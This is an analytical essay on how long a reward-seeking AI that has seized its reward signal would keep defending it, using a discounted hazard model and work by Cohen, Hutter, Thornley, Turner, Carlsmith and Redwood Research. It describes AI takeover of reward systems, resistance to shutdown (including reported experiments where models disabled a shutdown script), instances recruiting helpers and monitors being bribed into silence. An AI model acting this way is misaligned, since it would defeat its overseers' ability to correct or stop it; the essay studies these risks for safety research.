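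On the shifted scale, a wireheaded agent's maximum reward and death are both worth 0. The agent could make its maximum permanent by ending itself, which would be safer than guarding a signal that someone might recapture and turn negative. The agents in the argument for endless defense all use a scale on which losing control is worse than keeping it. Ring and Orseau's scale runs from 0 to 1, as does the number on the magic box. A trained model may not value shutdown at exactly zero, so the theorem does not imply that real systems would give up, but it does show that the first premise depends on how the agent values having no reward. The premise can also fail if the agent receives a single score at the end of an episode and nothing can change the score afterward.

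Cohen and Hutter concede that it matters a great deal whether the agent cares about later steps. In The Conversation, they suggest a possible ban on agents that plan over the long term, with extensive computation, in environments that include humans. Bengio and colleagues also list a short planning horizon among the ways to make an agent less dangerous. Still, the argument requires a less far-sighted agent than "the end of times" suggests. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) gives a formal version for an agent that discounts geometrically. Shutdown yields zero reward from then on, so the agent resists it whenever it expects more than zero from continuing. If tampering can fix every future reward at a level that no legitimate course can match, the optimal agent tampers.

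That result shows that a discounting agent has a reason to resist, but the strength of that reason, and so how much the agent would give up to resist, depends on its discount factor. The argument for permanent defence also assumes that training would produce an agent that cares about what happens after its episode ends, which is a separate question.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Hutter guessed that AIXI would probably not hack its reward system, because its long-term reward would be small. The only explanation he gave was the word "death", and he referred readers to Ring and Orseau for another view. Ten years later he co-wrote the paper with Cohen. Both positions rest on the agent's concern for later reward. A far-sighted agent leaves the signal alone if seizing it would get the agent killed, and seizes it if the agent could survive. The two cases differ in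 whether we assume the agent can beat whoever would stop it.

This assumption also determines when the agent acts. *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) considers an agent with discount factor γ that people shut down with probability p at each step. Its effective discount factor is γ(1 − p), because it must survive to collect later rewards. If conditions never change, the agent should confront people either immediately or never, because waiting only exposes it to more risk of shutdown. Bengio and colleagues' AI waits because it expects to become more powerful. The 2026 paper leaves out that case, noting that it would complicate the analysis.

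Other AI systems might also pose a threat that no amount of defence could remove. Cohen doubts that this would help people. He expects two AIs of similar ability to cooperate, because a system that deflects comets protects the reward of both. This is his judgement about what would benefit such systems, and it does not follow from the six assumptions.

People are reluctant to build a comet shield against a one-in-a-million risk because it would use resources they want for other things. Cohen points out that an agent has no built-in reason to regard spending energy as bad. Designers could subtract a penalty for energy use from its reward, but a wireheaded agent controls its reward and could remove the penalty. Before the takeover, time the agent spends on defence is also time not spent earning reward. Afterward, its reward stays at the maximum whatever else it does, so it gives up nothing by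 spending its spare capacity on protection.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) objects that writers on AI risk move too quickly from what would help an agent to what the agent will do. He says money would help him achieve many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare and the rule of law. An argument that an agent would disempower humanity has to show that it would pursue power to that degree, not only that it would benefit from power.

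This objection has little force against a pure reward-seeker, which by definition has nothing else to weigh against its reward. It has much more force against an AI that mostly wants reward but also cares a little about something else. Cutting the risk of losing its reward from one in a million to one in ten million gains less than a millionth of the total reward. An AI that valued leaving people alone at even a millionth of that total would leave them alone rather than reduce the risk further. The smaller the remaining risk, the weaker a competing value needs to be to stop further defence. Small competing values would do much less to restrain the AI early on, while people could still switch it off and the risk to its reward was large.

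### Whether a safe enough agent has anything left to do

An agent that has removed every serious threat might seem to have eventually reached quiescence. If it has a one-in-ten-million chance of ever losing its reward, all the defences it could still build can save at most one ten-millionth of its expected reward. Cohen accepts part of this. He says that once an agent is at least 1 − 10⁻¹⁰ sure of receiving maximum reward forever, doing things nobody has done before becomes less attractive, because something might go wrong. Adding another layer of defence carries some chance of an accident. If that chance is greater than the risk the new layer would remove, the agent should leave its defences as they are.

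This weakens the claim that the agent would always use more energy. The claim holds only if there is always another measure that removes more risk than it creates, which Cohen and Hutter assert but do not show. The agent could run out of such measures and stop expanding.

But an agent that has stopped expanding may still need to maintain what it has built. Parts wear out, power supplies fail, and any people it has left alive may try again. If the agent is safe because it keeps repairing the computer and watching for comets, its risk will rise when it stops, so a low remaining risk gives it no reason to stop.

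Martin and colleagues prove that AIXI's estimate of the probability of dying on its current course falls towards zero the longer it survives, whatever the true danger. Yet it may go on believing that a different course would kill it. In their words, it "learns that it will live forever, but not necessarily that it is immortal". An agent that had repaired its computer every week for a thousand years could be almost certain of surviving another thousand, and still expect to die if it stopped making repairs.

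The agent could eventually find that its defences need no further work, for instance because it has built machines that maintain themselves and the signal at least as reliably as it could. It could then stop acting without increasing the risk of losing the signal. The machines would continue the defence, and anyone who tried to switch the signal off would still have to get past them.

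## How much defence a given discount rate leads to

An agent that gives any weight to later reward has a reason to protect it, but that reason may be too weak to make the agent do much. A small model can quantify the strength of that reason for each discount factor γ. The model is an original illustration, not a result from the literature. Its numbers are arbitrary, so only the way they change with γ matters.

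### A constant hazard

Suppose a wireheaded agent receives a reward of 1 each day while it controls its signal. Between one day and the next it has a probability h, the hazard, of losing control permanently, after which it receives 0. Martin and colleagues treat death similarly, but they let its probability vary from step to step. Here h is constant at first.

Let V be the value of the agent's position, counting today's reward. The agent gets 1 today. With probability 1 − h it will be in the same position tomorrow, and tomorrow's position counts for γ times as much. So

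V = 1 + γ(1 − h)V, which gives V = 1/(1 − γ(1 − h)).

Without the hazard, the position would be worth 1/(1 − γ). The share of that value lost to the hazard is

L = γh/(1 − γ + γh).

With h = 0.0001, the agent keeps control for 10,000 days on average, or about 27 years, and has a 3.6% chance of losing it in any one year. At γ = 0.99 its position is worth 99.02 instead of 100, so L is about 1%.

L is both the largest share of its daily reward that the agent would give up for perfect safety and the largest one-off risk of losing everything that it would accept to get it. If the agent could remove the hazard by giving up a share c of each day's reward, its position would be worth (1 − c)/(1 − γ), which is more than V as long as c is less than L. If it could instead remove the hazard with a single gamble that has a probability q of losing everything at once, its position would be worth (1 − q)/(1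 − γ), which is more than V as long as q is less than L.

| γ | Effective horizon | L at h = 0.01 | L at h = 0.0001 | L at h = 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 days | 8% | 0.09% | 0.0009% |
| 0.99 | 100 days | 50% | 1% | 0.01% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 days | 91% | 9% | 0.1% |
| 0.9999 | 10,000 days | 99% | 50% | 1% |

L reaches about 50% when the hazard equals 1 − γ, which is when the agent expects to keep control for about as long as its effective horizon. If it expects to keep control for much longer, the hazard reduces its discounted reward only slightly.

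After a takeover, defence may no longer reduce the agent's reward, so the limit on the risk it would accept matters more than the limit on the reward it would give up. An attempt to subdue everyone who might switch it off could still fail and cause it to lose the signal. Suppose such an attempt would remove a hazard of 0.0001 and has a 5% chance of ending in disaster for the agent. The agent gains by trying only if L is above 5%, which requires an effective horizon of at least about 527 days. The required horizon falls to 102 days if the chance of disaster is 1%, and rises to about 10,000 days if it is 50%.

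Steep discounting therefore rules out expansion that is risky or gives up much reward when the hazard is already low, but it limits such expansion much less when the hazard is high. An agent with γ = 0.9 would accept only a 1-in-1,100 chance of disaster to remove a hazard of 0.0001, but it would accept a chance of about 1 in 12 to remove a hazard of 0.01. People trying to reverse a takeover they have just discovered could easily impose a hazard of 1% a day or more, so an agent with a short horizon is most dangerous while people are trying to stop it.

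Even at γ = 0.9, the agent would lower the hazard if it could do so without loss or risk, because L is above zero whenever γ and h are. It would keep its locks closed and its passwords secret, and it would refuse to hand the signal back if it lost nothing by refusing. But it would not start a war to protect its signal from a one-in-ten-thousand daily risk.

An agent can usually reduce its hazard but not eliminate it, and discounting makes each further reduction worth less than the one before. At γ = 0.999, an agent facing a hazard of 0.0001 would accept a one-off risk of up to 8.2% to cut the hazard to a tenth. It would accept up to 0.9% for a second tenfold cut and 0.09% for a third. So discounting makes the agent stop adding defences sooner.

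The table depends on two assumptions in the model. The first is that losing control means a reward of 0 for ever. If people took back control of the signal and returned the agent to honest work that earned it 0.5 a day, it would have half as much to lose, so L would halve. The second is that a step lasts a day. If γ were 0.9999 per second, the agent's effective horizon would be under three hours, and a hazard of 0.0001 per day would reduce its value by only about 0.001%. An agent with γ = 0.9999 could therefore accept even odds of losing everything or almost no risk, depending on how often it acts.

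### Windows, deadlines and ageing

On day 1, an agent with a fixed end on day 30 and one with a 30-day moving window are equally willing to defend their reward, because each cares about 30 days of it. The hazard has no chance to remove the first day's reward and 29 chances to remove the last day's, so the average across the 30 days is 14.5 chances. With h = 0.0001, L is therefore about 0.15%, the same as for a geometric agent with γ of about 0.935.

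The two agents then diverge. On day 16 the fixed-end agent has 15 days of reward left, including today's, and its L has fallen to 0.07%. By day 29 its L is 0.005%, and on day 30 it has nothing left to protect, because the only reward it still cares about has arrived. The window agent's L is still 0.15% on day 30 and on day 3,000, and it stays there for as long as the agent runs, so the agent is always willing to give up a little for safety.

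A power discount makes an agent more defensive as it ages. Under the quadratic discount, 1/(t(t+1)), an agent facing the same hazard has an L of 0.08% on day 1, 4% on day 100, 20% on day 1,000 and 60% on day 10,000. In the first week after seizing its signal, it might be content to keep the doors locked. Thirty years later, it would accept a more than 50% chance of losing everything in return for perfect safety, even though neither its situation nor its weighting had changed. People who judged it by its first months would badly underestimate how far it would later go to defend its signal.

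### What patience adds to the price

In *The Shutdown Problem*, Thornley (2024) reaches a similar conclusion about patience without assuming any particular discount. He asks how to design an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems about why this is hard.

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) restates a result for the case where defence requires no sacrifice. The agent can leave a shutdown button alone, make a press less likely or make one more likely, and its action changes nothing else. Under six conditions, an agent that prefers its prospects with the button unpressed will reliably try to prevent the press. Neither the agent's patience nor the strength of its preference matters, because it gives up nothing by preventing the press.

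Thornley's third theorem shows that an agent with a preference about shutdown will sometimes give up utility to influence whether it happens. The theorem assumes only a little patience, meaning that in at least one case the agent accepts less utility at an earlier step for more at a later one. Suppose it prefers 4 units today and 7 tomorrow to 5 on both days. If it also prefers 5 on both days to 5 today followed by shutdown, then it prefers 4 and 7 to 5 and shutdown, so it would give up a unit today to avoid being shut down tomorrow. If it preferred shutdown to continuing, a parallel argument shows that it would give up something to bring shutdown about. Thornley concludes that "patience trades off against shutdownability", because more patient agents will sacrifice more to influence the shutdown button. He adds that patience also makes agents more useful.

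The theorem proves that such sacrifices occur in some cases, but not how large they are. For a discounting agent, the hazard model can be used to calculate their size. Suppose people will certainly switch the agent off in 30 days unless it gives up some of today's reward to stop them. The reward at stake is worth γ^30/(1 − γ) times today's reward. At γ = 0.9 that comes to 0.42, so the agent would give up at most 42% of today's reward. At γ = 0.99 it comes to 74, so the agent would give up all of today's reward. The agent with γ = 0.9 would do the same once the shutdown was 21 days away.

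Holtman (2020), in *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation*, simulates an agent that gives up output to delay a button press. The agent runs a car factory for 25 steps. In each step it can build ten petrol cars, or build nine and use the remaining capacity to lobby. Each petrol car earns 2 until people press a button to stop petrol production, and −2 afterward. An electric car always earns 1. If the agent does nothing, people press the button at the end of step 6. The agent lobbies whenever lobbying can delay the press at all. When one step of lobbying delays the press by 1.5 steps or more, the agent postpones it for the factory's whole lifetime.

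Holtman also varied the reward for electric cars after the press. The agent stopped lobbying at 2 per car and lobbied for an earlier press above 2, as one would expect from Thornley's theorem. When lobbying was weak, the agent built petrol cars at full capacity for the first five steps and lobbied only just before the press. It could wait because it knew when the press was coming, whereas an agent facing a constant hazard has no safe period in which to delay its defence.

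Both kinds of result assume that the agent has no objection to tampering with the button as such. Thorstad questions this. His dog will drop something it would rather eat when he asks, which he explains by distinguishing what the dog wants unconditionally from what it wants once someone has asked. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running unless asked to stop. Like his point about robbing a bank, this argument has little force against a pure reward-seeker, which would obey only for reward, and a wireheaded agent no longer needs people to get it.

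We can learn little from experiments on current models about how much they would give up to defend their reward. Thorstad describes one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of mathematics problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would run a shutdown script. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 found ways to keep answering problems 88% to 95% of the time. But the models had been told to finish the problems, so resisting shutdown advanced the task and required no sacrifice. When Google DeepMind researchers told three leading models how to let the shutdown happen, the resistance disappeared. To measure patience, an experiment would have to make models give up some reward to resist shutdown, and vary how much of their reward came later.

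### Taking the discount away

At γ = 1 the formula for L gives 100% for any hazard above zero, so an agent that doesn't discount would give up any share of its reward short of all of it, or accept any risk short of certainty, in exchange for perfect safety. With a constant hazard h its position is worth 1/h, so cutting the hazard to a tenth always makes the position ten times as valuable. The agent would accept up to a 90% risk of losing everything to make that cut, whether the hazard was one in ten thousand or one in a billion. The agent with γ = 0.9999 would accept a 45% risk to cut a hazard of one in ten thousand to a tenth, but only about a 0.0009% risk when the hazard was one in a billion, so even very light discounting eventually stops the expansion.

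If the hazard stays constant, however small, the agent will eventually lose its signal. At 0.0001 a day, it has a 37% chance of keeping the signal for 10,000 days and about a 0.005% chance of keeping it for 100,000. It has a chance of keeping the signal for ever only if the hazards on all future days add up to a finite number. If the agent started at 0.0001 a day and halved its hazard every year, the total would be about 0.073 and it would have a 93% chance of never losing the signal. If instead the hazard in year n were 1/n of its level in the first year, the total would grow without limit and the agent would be certain to lose the signal eventually, though it would still have a 59% chance of keeping it for a million years.

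So even very good protection is not enough for an agent that wants to last for ever, unless it keeps improving fast enough. This fits Cohen's argument, except that the hazard might also fall by itself, for example if the people who threatened the signal died out. The agent would then have less to build.

Without discounting, plans can't always be compared by their expected total reward, because that total can be infinite, as it is in both examples of a falling hazard. One alternative is to compare the average reward per day over an ever longer period. Hutter points out the serious drawback that changing the reward on a finite number of days doesn't change this long-run average. A plan that earns nothing for a million days and then 1 a day for ever has an average of 1, the same as a plan that earns 1 a day from today. An agent that maximises average reward is therefore indifferent to any finite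 delay.

In the hazard model, average reward equals the probability of keeping control for ever. If the agent loses control after a billion years, its long-run average is still 0. When the agent can make its hazards add up to a finite number, it therefore cares only about raising its chance of lasting for ever. When some danger keeps the hazard above a fixed positive level whatever the agent does, every plan has an average of 0, and the agent has no reason to prefer a hazard of one in a billion to a hazard of one half. An agent that maximised its total reward would also ignore delay, but it would still defend itself in that case.

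### Agents that wait for ever

Without a discount or a deadline, an agent can also fail by postponing its reward indefinitely. Hutter gives an example under the heading "Immortal agents are lazy". For every √l days of work in a row, the agent can take l days of holiday, and only the holidays bring reward. It gets 100 days off for 10 days of work, and 10,000 days off for 100 days of work. An agent that lives 110 days does best to work the first 10 and rest for the other 100. If it instead alternated two days of work with four days off, it would get reward on only two-thirds of its days. An agent that lives 10,100 days should work the first 100.

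The longer the agent lives, the longer it should work before its holiday. Hutter concludes that in the limit of an infinite lifetime, the agent keeps postponing its holiday forever and gets no reward, the worst possible result. Discounting prevents this. An agent with γ = 0.99 that plans one stretch of work followed by one holiday should stop working after 19 days, because the delay from further work would lower its discounted reward by more than the work would add.

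*The Procrastination Paradox* (Yudkowsky, 2013) reports a related theorem from a workshop at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. An endless line of agents act one per step, and each can press a button. Each agent gets a utility of 1 if the button is pressed at that agent's step or later. An agent presses unless it can prove that a later one will. The agent at step 1 reasons that the agent at step 2 will either press or have a proof that someone after it will. It trusts such proofs, so it concludes that a later agent will press even if it doesn't, and it leaves the button alone. Every agent reasons the same way, so nobody presses.

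The theorem is about an infinite series of formal theories. Each extends Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers, and proves that the next one is sound, meaning that what it proves is true. Marcello Herreshoff, Benja Fallenstein and Stuart Armstrong showed that such theories have only "nonstandard" models, which contain extra elements beyond the ordinary whole numbers. Such a theory can include the claim that someone presses the button at some step, even though nobody presses it at any ordinary step. Someone replying in the discussion of *reflective oracles and the procrastination paradox* wrote that the reasoning has no base case, because each agent relies on the next and no agent is last. With a finite number of agents, somebody presses the button. The writer doubted that such endless deferral could happen in real life.

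The agents in these cases must choose between getting the reward and preparing for it. A wireheaded agent doesn't face that choice, because its reward keeps coming while it works on its defences. In *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020), an agent that believes its horizon is infinite keeps sacrificing utility to maintain a reservoir. A wireheaded agent could maintain its defences for just as long without that sacrifice.

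The agent could still put off the defence itself, but it would be exposed to the hazard on every day that it waits. If perfect safety is available today, each day's delay reduces its expected discounted reward by γh/(1 − γ) times the daily reward. With a daily hazard of 0.0001, the loss is 0.0009 of a day's reward at γ = 0.9, or about a minute's worth, and a full day's reward at γ = 0.9999. An agent that maximises average reward does not discount for delay, but it also loses by waiting, because a year of exposure lowers its chance of lasting for ever by 3.6%.

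Waiting can still be worthwhile if it makes the agent's next move safer. Suppose a far-sighted agent could remove the hazard by taking a gamble, with a 10% chance of losing everything if it acts now or 5% if it prepares for a year. If it waits, its chance of surviving both the year and the gamble is 0.964 × 0.95, or about 92%, compared with 90% if it acts at once, so it waits. If a second year of preparation would reduce the risk only from 5% to 4%, waiting would lower its chance from 95% to about 93%, so it would act. The hazard gives the agent a reason to stop waiting, which it lacks in the paradox of the button.

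The deadline matters less as the agent becomes safer. At a hazard of one in a billion per day, putting off a possible improvement for a century adds only about 0.004 percentage points to the agent's chance of losing control. Until something raised the hazard, an outside observer might find it hard to tell an agent that waited this long from one that had become quiescent.

### Power-seeking theorems and the discount factor

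The hazard model describes an agent whose goal is known. A more general set of results asks what most goals would lead an agent to do. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, measure the power an agent has in a given state by how well it could do from there, averaged over many possible reward functions:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)].

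Here V* is the value of acting optimally from state s, and R(s) is the reward for being in s now, which the agent can no longer influence. The factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1. If each state's reward is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in a dead end such as shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. An agent that can settle in the better of two states has a power of 2/3, the average of the higher of two draws. Both figures hold for every γ between 0 and 1.

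The definition scales γ out, so it shows which state is better for most goals but not how much reward an agent would give up to reach it. Without the scaling, the difference in value between the two states is γ/(6(1 − γ)), which is 1.5 at γ = 0.9 and about 1,667 at γ = 0.9999. The difference grows with patience, as the value of safety does in the hazard model.

The theorems' conclusions also depend on γ. At γ = 0 the agent considers only its next reward. If rewards are drawn independently from the same distribution, each possible next state is equally likely to have the highest reward, so a path that leads to more options has no advantage. For γ between 0 and 1, *Generalizing the Power-Seeking Theorems*, a summary of the results, says that agents are more likely to head for a part of the future with strictly more options, provided it contains a copy of the smaller part, including the paths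 through it. At γ = 1 the paths no longer need to match, because the time taken to arrive doesn't matter to an agent that doesn't discount. The agent then tends to go where it can choose among the most final states.

As Thorstad notes, the result most relevant to shutdown applies to agents that do not discount future reward. Shutdown is a single final state, so an agent that maximises average reward will avoid it under most reward functions if it has many other final states to choose from. The result therefore does not show that a trained system with an effective horizon of a few hundred steps would avoid being switched off.

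Even without discounting, an action that gains more power isn't always the best one for most goals. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an environment in which, at γ = 1, going north leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and going northeast leads to one with a power of 2/3. Going north is optimal for only a third of reward functions, and going northeast for two-thirds. The theorems describe tendencies across goals, and a reward function that rewards only being shut down gives the shutdown state the highest power. A wireheaded agent has one particular goal, a high number in its register for as long as its horizon lasts, so the hazard model is more informative about it than an average over goals.

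A result from Turner and colleagues helps explain why the hazard in the model is a chance of losing control permanently. If an agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the power of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.001 at γ = 0.999. So a patient agent, even one with a horizon of thousands of days, would have little reason to fight people who took its signal away if it could always get the signal back the next day.

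## What an episodic reward-seeker does once its reward is secure

An on-episode reward-seeker resembles the agent with a fixed end date, which defends its reward less and less and then stops. The resemblance holds only if the episode has a fixed end, and several ordinary ways of giving reward leave the end open or let the AI move it.

### What counts as an episode

In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith distinguishes two meanings of "episode." The intuitive episode is a natural-seeming unit, such as a game of chess or a conversation with a user, that developers choose to call an episode and reward at its end. The incentivized episode is the period after an action for which training directly punishes the model if it ignores the action's consequences. If training runs from January 1 to July 1, the incentivized episode may be far shorter than six months but can't be longer,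 because no update to the model can have depended on anything that happened after July 1.

Developers can easily mistake an intuitive episode for the incentivized one. Suppose that each day an agent can either take a reward of 1 for itself or give a reward of 10 to the next day's agent, and that the developers call each day an episode. An agent that cared only about its own day would take the 1. Carlsmith reports that Krueger and colleagues (2020) ran this test on simple agents. Agents trained with policy gradients, a method that makes rewarded actions more likely, took the 1. Q-learning, which estimates how much reward each action leads to, sometimes produced agents that gave away the 10 almost 90% of the time, even though the algorithm ignored reward on later days. For those agents, the day was an intuitive episode but not the incentivized one.

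Redwood Research defines an episode as a set of actions that share reward, however long those actions take. It points out that work from many separate transcripts might together determine one reward, in which case all of it belongs to a single episode. So an AI that finishes its part in an hour could still have a reason to care what happens to the other parts a week later.

The length of the episode also affects whether the AI would try to seize its reward at all. Carlsmith imagines a case where no takeover will be feasible for at least six months. An on-episode reward-seeker whose episode ends sooner then has no reason to work towards a takeover, and it will report other AIs that are planning one if doing so earns it reward. Carlsmith notes that with month-long episodes, it has a reason to join any effort to seize the reward process that will bring it more reward within the month.

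Suppose a capable AI takes control of its reward six hours into a 24-hour episode. How long it defends that control depends on how it receives its reward, who can change the reward afterwards, and what the AI considers its episode to be.

### One score or a running total

Developers of language models usually give a single reward at the end of an episode. Suppose the AI has seized the grading program, which will produce one score at hour 24. At hour 6 it has no reward yet and must keep control for another 18 hours. If it has a 1% chance of losing control each hour, it has a 16.5% chance of losing control before the score arrives. Under the hazard model, it would accept a gamble with up to that much risk of disaster if success would make its control perfectly safe. Once the score arrives at hour 24, if nothing can change it, the AI has no further reason to protect anything.

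An AI that receives a single score at the end of the day has its whole reward at stake until the last minute. If the same AI received a reward every hour, it would accept a risk of only about 9% at hour 6, because a loss late in the day would take away only the hours that were left. By hour 23 it would have only one hour's reward at stake. An AI that also cared slightly about leaving people alone might therefore stop defending an hourly reward by the evening.

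If the AI can make the grading program record the score immediately and close the episode, it should do so at hour 6, because waiting only exposes it to the hazard. It would then do nothing more, and it would have little reason to hide what it had done. Redwood Research observes that a reward-seeker might not mind getting caught, partly because it might not care what happens after it has rewarded itself, and partly because the present episode is its only chance. This is one reason Redwood Research expects developers to notice such AIs before they become dangerous.

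A running total can have the opposite effect. Suppose the AI receives a reward of 1 each hour until a program ends the episode, nominally after 24 hours, and the AI can stop that program. Every hour of delay brings another hour of reward. With the same 1% hazard, the remaining 18 hours are worth about 16 hours of reward on average, while an episode that never ends is worth 99, about six times as much. Once the AI has stopped the program, it is in the same position as the agent that does not discount at all, and it defends its reward indefinitely.

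This result depends on what the AI learned to want. It might value reward up to hour 24, or reward until the episode ends. If every training episode lasted exactly 24 hours, both goals led to the same actions, so the rewards favoured neither. Developers can make the difference matter less by capping total reward, since an AI that has reached the cap gains nothing from extra hours.

### A score that people can change later

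In practice, developers might change a score after the AI has received it, a possibility this section has so far left out. For example, someone might discover in March that code the AI wrote in January has a serious flaw, lower the score and train the model on the correction. Developers have good reasons to do this, because they can judge work better once they have seen its results. A model trained this way would come to favour actions whose scores stay high after all the revisions.

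Carlsmith warns that this practice could inadvertently extend the episode. If caring about its reward makes a model want "some number stored in some database" never to change, the model has a reason to gain power and hold it for as long as the database exists. He doesn't think such a model is strictly an on-episode reward-seeker, but he considers it close to one.

Whether the AI ever stops defending its reward depends on whether it cares about the number used in training or the number stored afterwards. Training adjusts a model's weights at a particular moment, using a particular number. Redwood Research describes an AI that wants that number to be high, and that would overwrite it even if the logged reward stayed low. Once the weights have been adjusted, editing the log can't change which number was used, so an AI that wanted only this could stop. An AI that wanted the stored number to stay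 high would defend it indefinitely because, like the agent that maximises average reward, it would care only about the chance that nobody ever changes the number.

If revisions have a closing date, the AI's defence of its reward has an end, though possibly a distant one. Suppose developers can revise scores for only 30 days. Under the same 1% hourly hazard, an AI that did nothing to protect its score would have about one chance in 1,400 of keeping it for the full 30 days. It would therefore accept almost any risk to remove the hazard, whereas the AI with 18 hours to wait would refuse a gamble with a 1-in-5 chance of disaster. The two AIs might do identical daily work and differ only in the rule about revisions.

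Developers could make the reward final sooner by deleting the transcript after grading it, so that nobody could train on it again. Redwood Research suggests something like this for AIs that monitor other AIs, and thinks developers might lose little by it, since they can generate new responses to the same situation. The AI might also try to destroy the means of revising its reward, but wiping the training software would not be enough while people remained who could write it again.

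### An AI that always acts as if it were in training

After hour 24, our AI may have no episode. People may be using it for work without training it, or they may have lost control of it entirely. Redwood Research acknowledges "genuine ambiguity" about what an AI that wants reward on the current episode does when it believes there is no such reward.

It may keep acting on the possibility that it is in training, no matter how much evidence points the other way. Redwood Research calls such a reward-seeker "conditioning". It identifies the most likely way it could still be in training and does what would earn reward there. Training somewhat tends to produce this habit, because an AI that stopped seeking reward whenever it believed it was outside training would sometimes be wrong and lose reward. The tendency may be weak if, during training, the AI is never as sure that it is outside training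 as it will be after release.

At hour 25, the conditioning AI might conclude that a new episode has begun, with a new reward to secure. It would then defend its control for another day, and do the same the day after. Although it would never plan beyond the current episode, people trying to regain control would face an endless defence. The AI might instead conclude that the most likely training situation is a test, in which graders are watching how it behaves after an apparent takeover. If it thought they would reward it for handing back control, it would do so. Which conclusion it reached would depend on its past training.

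A non-conditioning AI gives its desire for reward less weight as it becomes more certain that training is over. If it put the chance that it was still in training at 1 in 1,000, a desire a thousandth as strong as its desire for reward would influence it equally. Its defence of the reward signal would fade, and its behaviour would depend on its other desires. If it had some concern for people, it might start to behave well, but if it also had a slight desire for lasting power, it might keep defending its position for that reason instead.

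### Many instances, each with its own day

Developers often run many instances of a model, which are copies working on different tasks at the same time. Suppose a scheduler starts a new instance every hour, and each has its own 24-hour episode. An instance that started at hour 0 and seized the grading system at hour 6 stops caring about reward at hour 24, but the instance that started at hour 23 cares until hour 47. If control of the system raises every instance's score, each one has a reason to protect it until its own episode ends. The defence then ends 24 hours after the last instance starts. Together the instances behave much like a single agent with a moving window, although each has a fixed end.

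The instances don't need to care about each other for this to happen. Redwood Research (2026) argues that training would remove such concern from an on-episode reward-seeker, because an AI that gave weight to rewards on other episodes would sometimes sacrifice reward on its own episode. In this example, the instances share an interest in one grading system. But if the first instance had raised only its own score, the others would gain nothing by protecting that score.

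Suppose one instance of an episodic reward-seeker works as a monitor and earns reward for reporting misbehaviour. Redwood Research thinks the monitor would probably report another instance of the same model, since staying silent would risk its own reward and it would gain nothing from the other's success. The monitor might stay silent if the other instance convinced it that it would get a share of the reward after a takeover. The other instance could easily keep that promise by giving the monitor a high score for the transcript in which it kept quiet. Redwood Research is unsure how much to worry about this, because a monitor might not care about rewards that arrive so late.

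The number of instances may also grow after the takeover. An instance at hour 20 that expects trouble could start a helper whose own episode would run to hour 44, and that helper might start another at hour 40. None of them would want the chain to continue for its own sake, and it would stop once no instance with time left could benefit from more help. It probably wouldn't stop while people kept trying to take the system back.

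### Wanting the return on a single action

An AI could also care about less than its whole episode. Reinforcement learning strengthens each action according to the return that follows it, so Redwood Research considers an AI that cares about the return on its current action but not on any other, including its own earlier and later actions.

If the only reward comes at the end of the episode and there is no discount, every action has the same return. The return-seeker then has the same incentives at every step as an on-episode reward-seeker, and the two behave alike in ordinary work. Geometric discounting of several rewards also keeps incentives aligned across actions, because it is time consistent. Incentives can differ slightly between actions when training treats the actions separately, for example when an algorithm limits how much any one action can change the model.

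Developers could produce such an AI on purpose. A method called Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval adds the overseer's approval to the return on each action, so that each action has its own target. Developers could then drop the approval term after training, and the AI would do ordinary work as well as an on-episode reward-seeker. Redwood Research finds the idea less plausible if an action is as small as a single word or part of a word, because the AI would have very little computation to consider its own interests.

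The advantage for safety is that hardly any AI could take over the world with one action. A takeover at hour 6 would require thousands of actions, and the AI choosing each one wouldn't care about the reward for the others. Each action would risk getting the AI caught, while the benefit would be spread across all of them, so at every step the AI would be tempted to leave the dangerous part to another step. At the earlier steps, it would also have to trust that the AI at the last steps would share the reward. Philosophers call this problem Parfit's hitchhiker, after a thought experiment in which a driver will rescue a man stranded in the desert only if he expects the man to pay on reaching town, but once in town the man gains nothing by paying.

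Redwood Research doesn't find this very reassuring. An action that had full control of the reward system could reward all the others while giving up almost nothing, so even a slight inclination to keep a bargain would be enough. After a successful takeover, the return-seeker's narrow aims would help people less than before, since each action's return would depend on the same signal. The return-seeker would defend that signal in the same circumstances as an on-episode reward-seeker, as long as its actions still had reward to come.

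An experiment might show which of these things an AI has learned to want. Redwood Research and Carlsmith both discuss "honest tests", in which developers truthfully offer an AI control of its own reward, in an isolated environment, to see whether it accepts. An on-episode reward-seeker has every reason to accept. Developers could then watch whether it went idle, interfered with the clock or started guarding the log. The AI would have to believe the offer, though, and training models to refuse such offers might mainly teach them not to believe them.

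### The boxed myopic agent

Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) make the strongest formal case for quiescence in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*. They prove that, under certain assumptions, an idealised agent called BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence) eventually has no interest in power over the outside world.

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and a reward between 0 and 1. No information can leave the room while its one door is closed. Pressing the button that opens the door ends the episode. The agent gets 0 for every remaining step, and then the door opens. The door locks again when an operator returns and starts the next episode. Each episode also has a time limit.

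The agent chooses its actions only to raise its reward on the current episode. It can affect the outside world only through the operator, and by the time the operator leaves the room, all of the episode's rewards have arrived. Even if the agent knew how to take over the outside world, doing so would not raise its reward. Cohen and colleagues contrast this with AIXI, which they expect would eventually seek arbitrary power to control its reward.

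Inside the room, BoMAI has a reason to keep the operator from pressing the button, by argument or by pressure, because it would lose all its remaining reward if the operator left early. Cohen and colleagues write that any power it sought would be "bounded in scope to within the box". BoMAI therefore defends its reward only until the time limit, then becomes quiescent.

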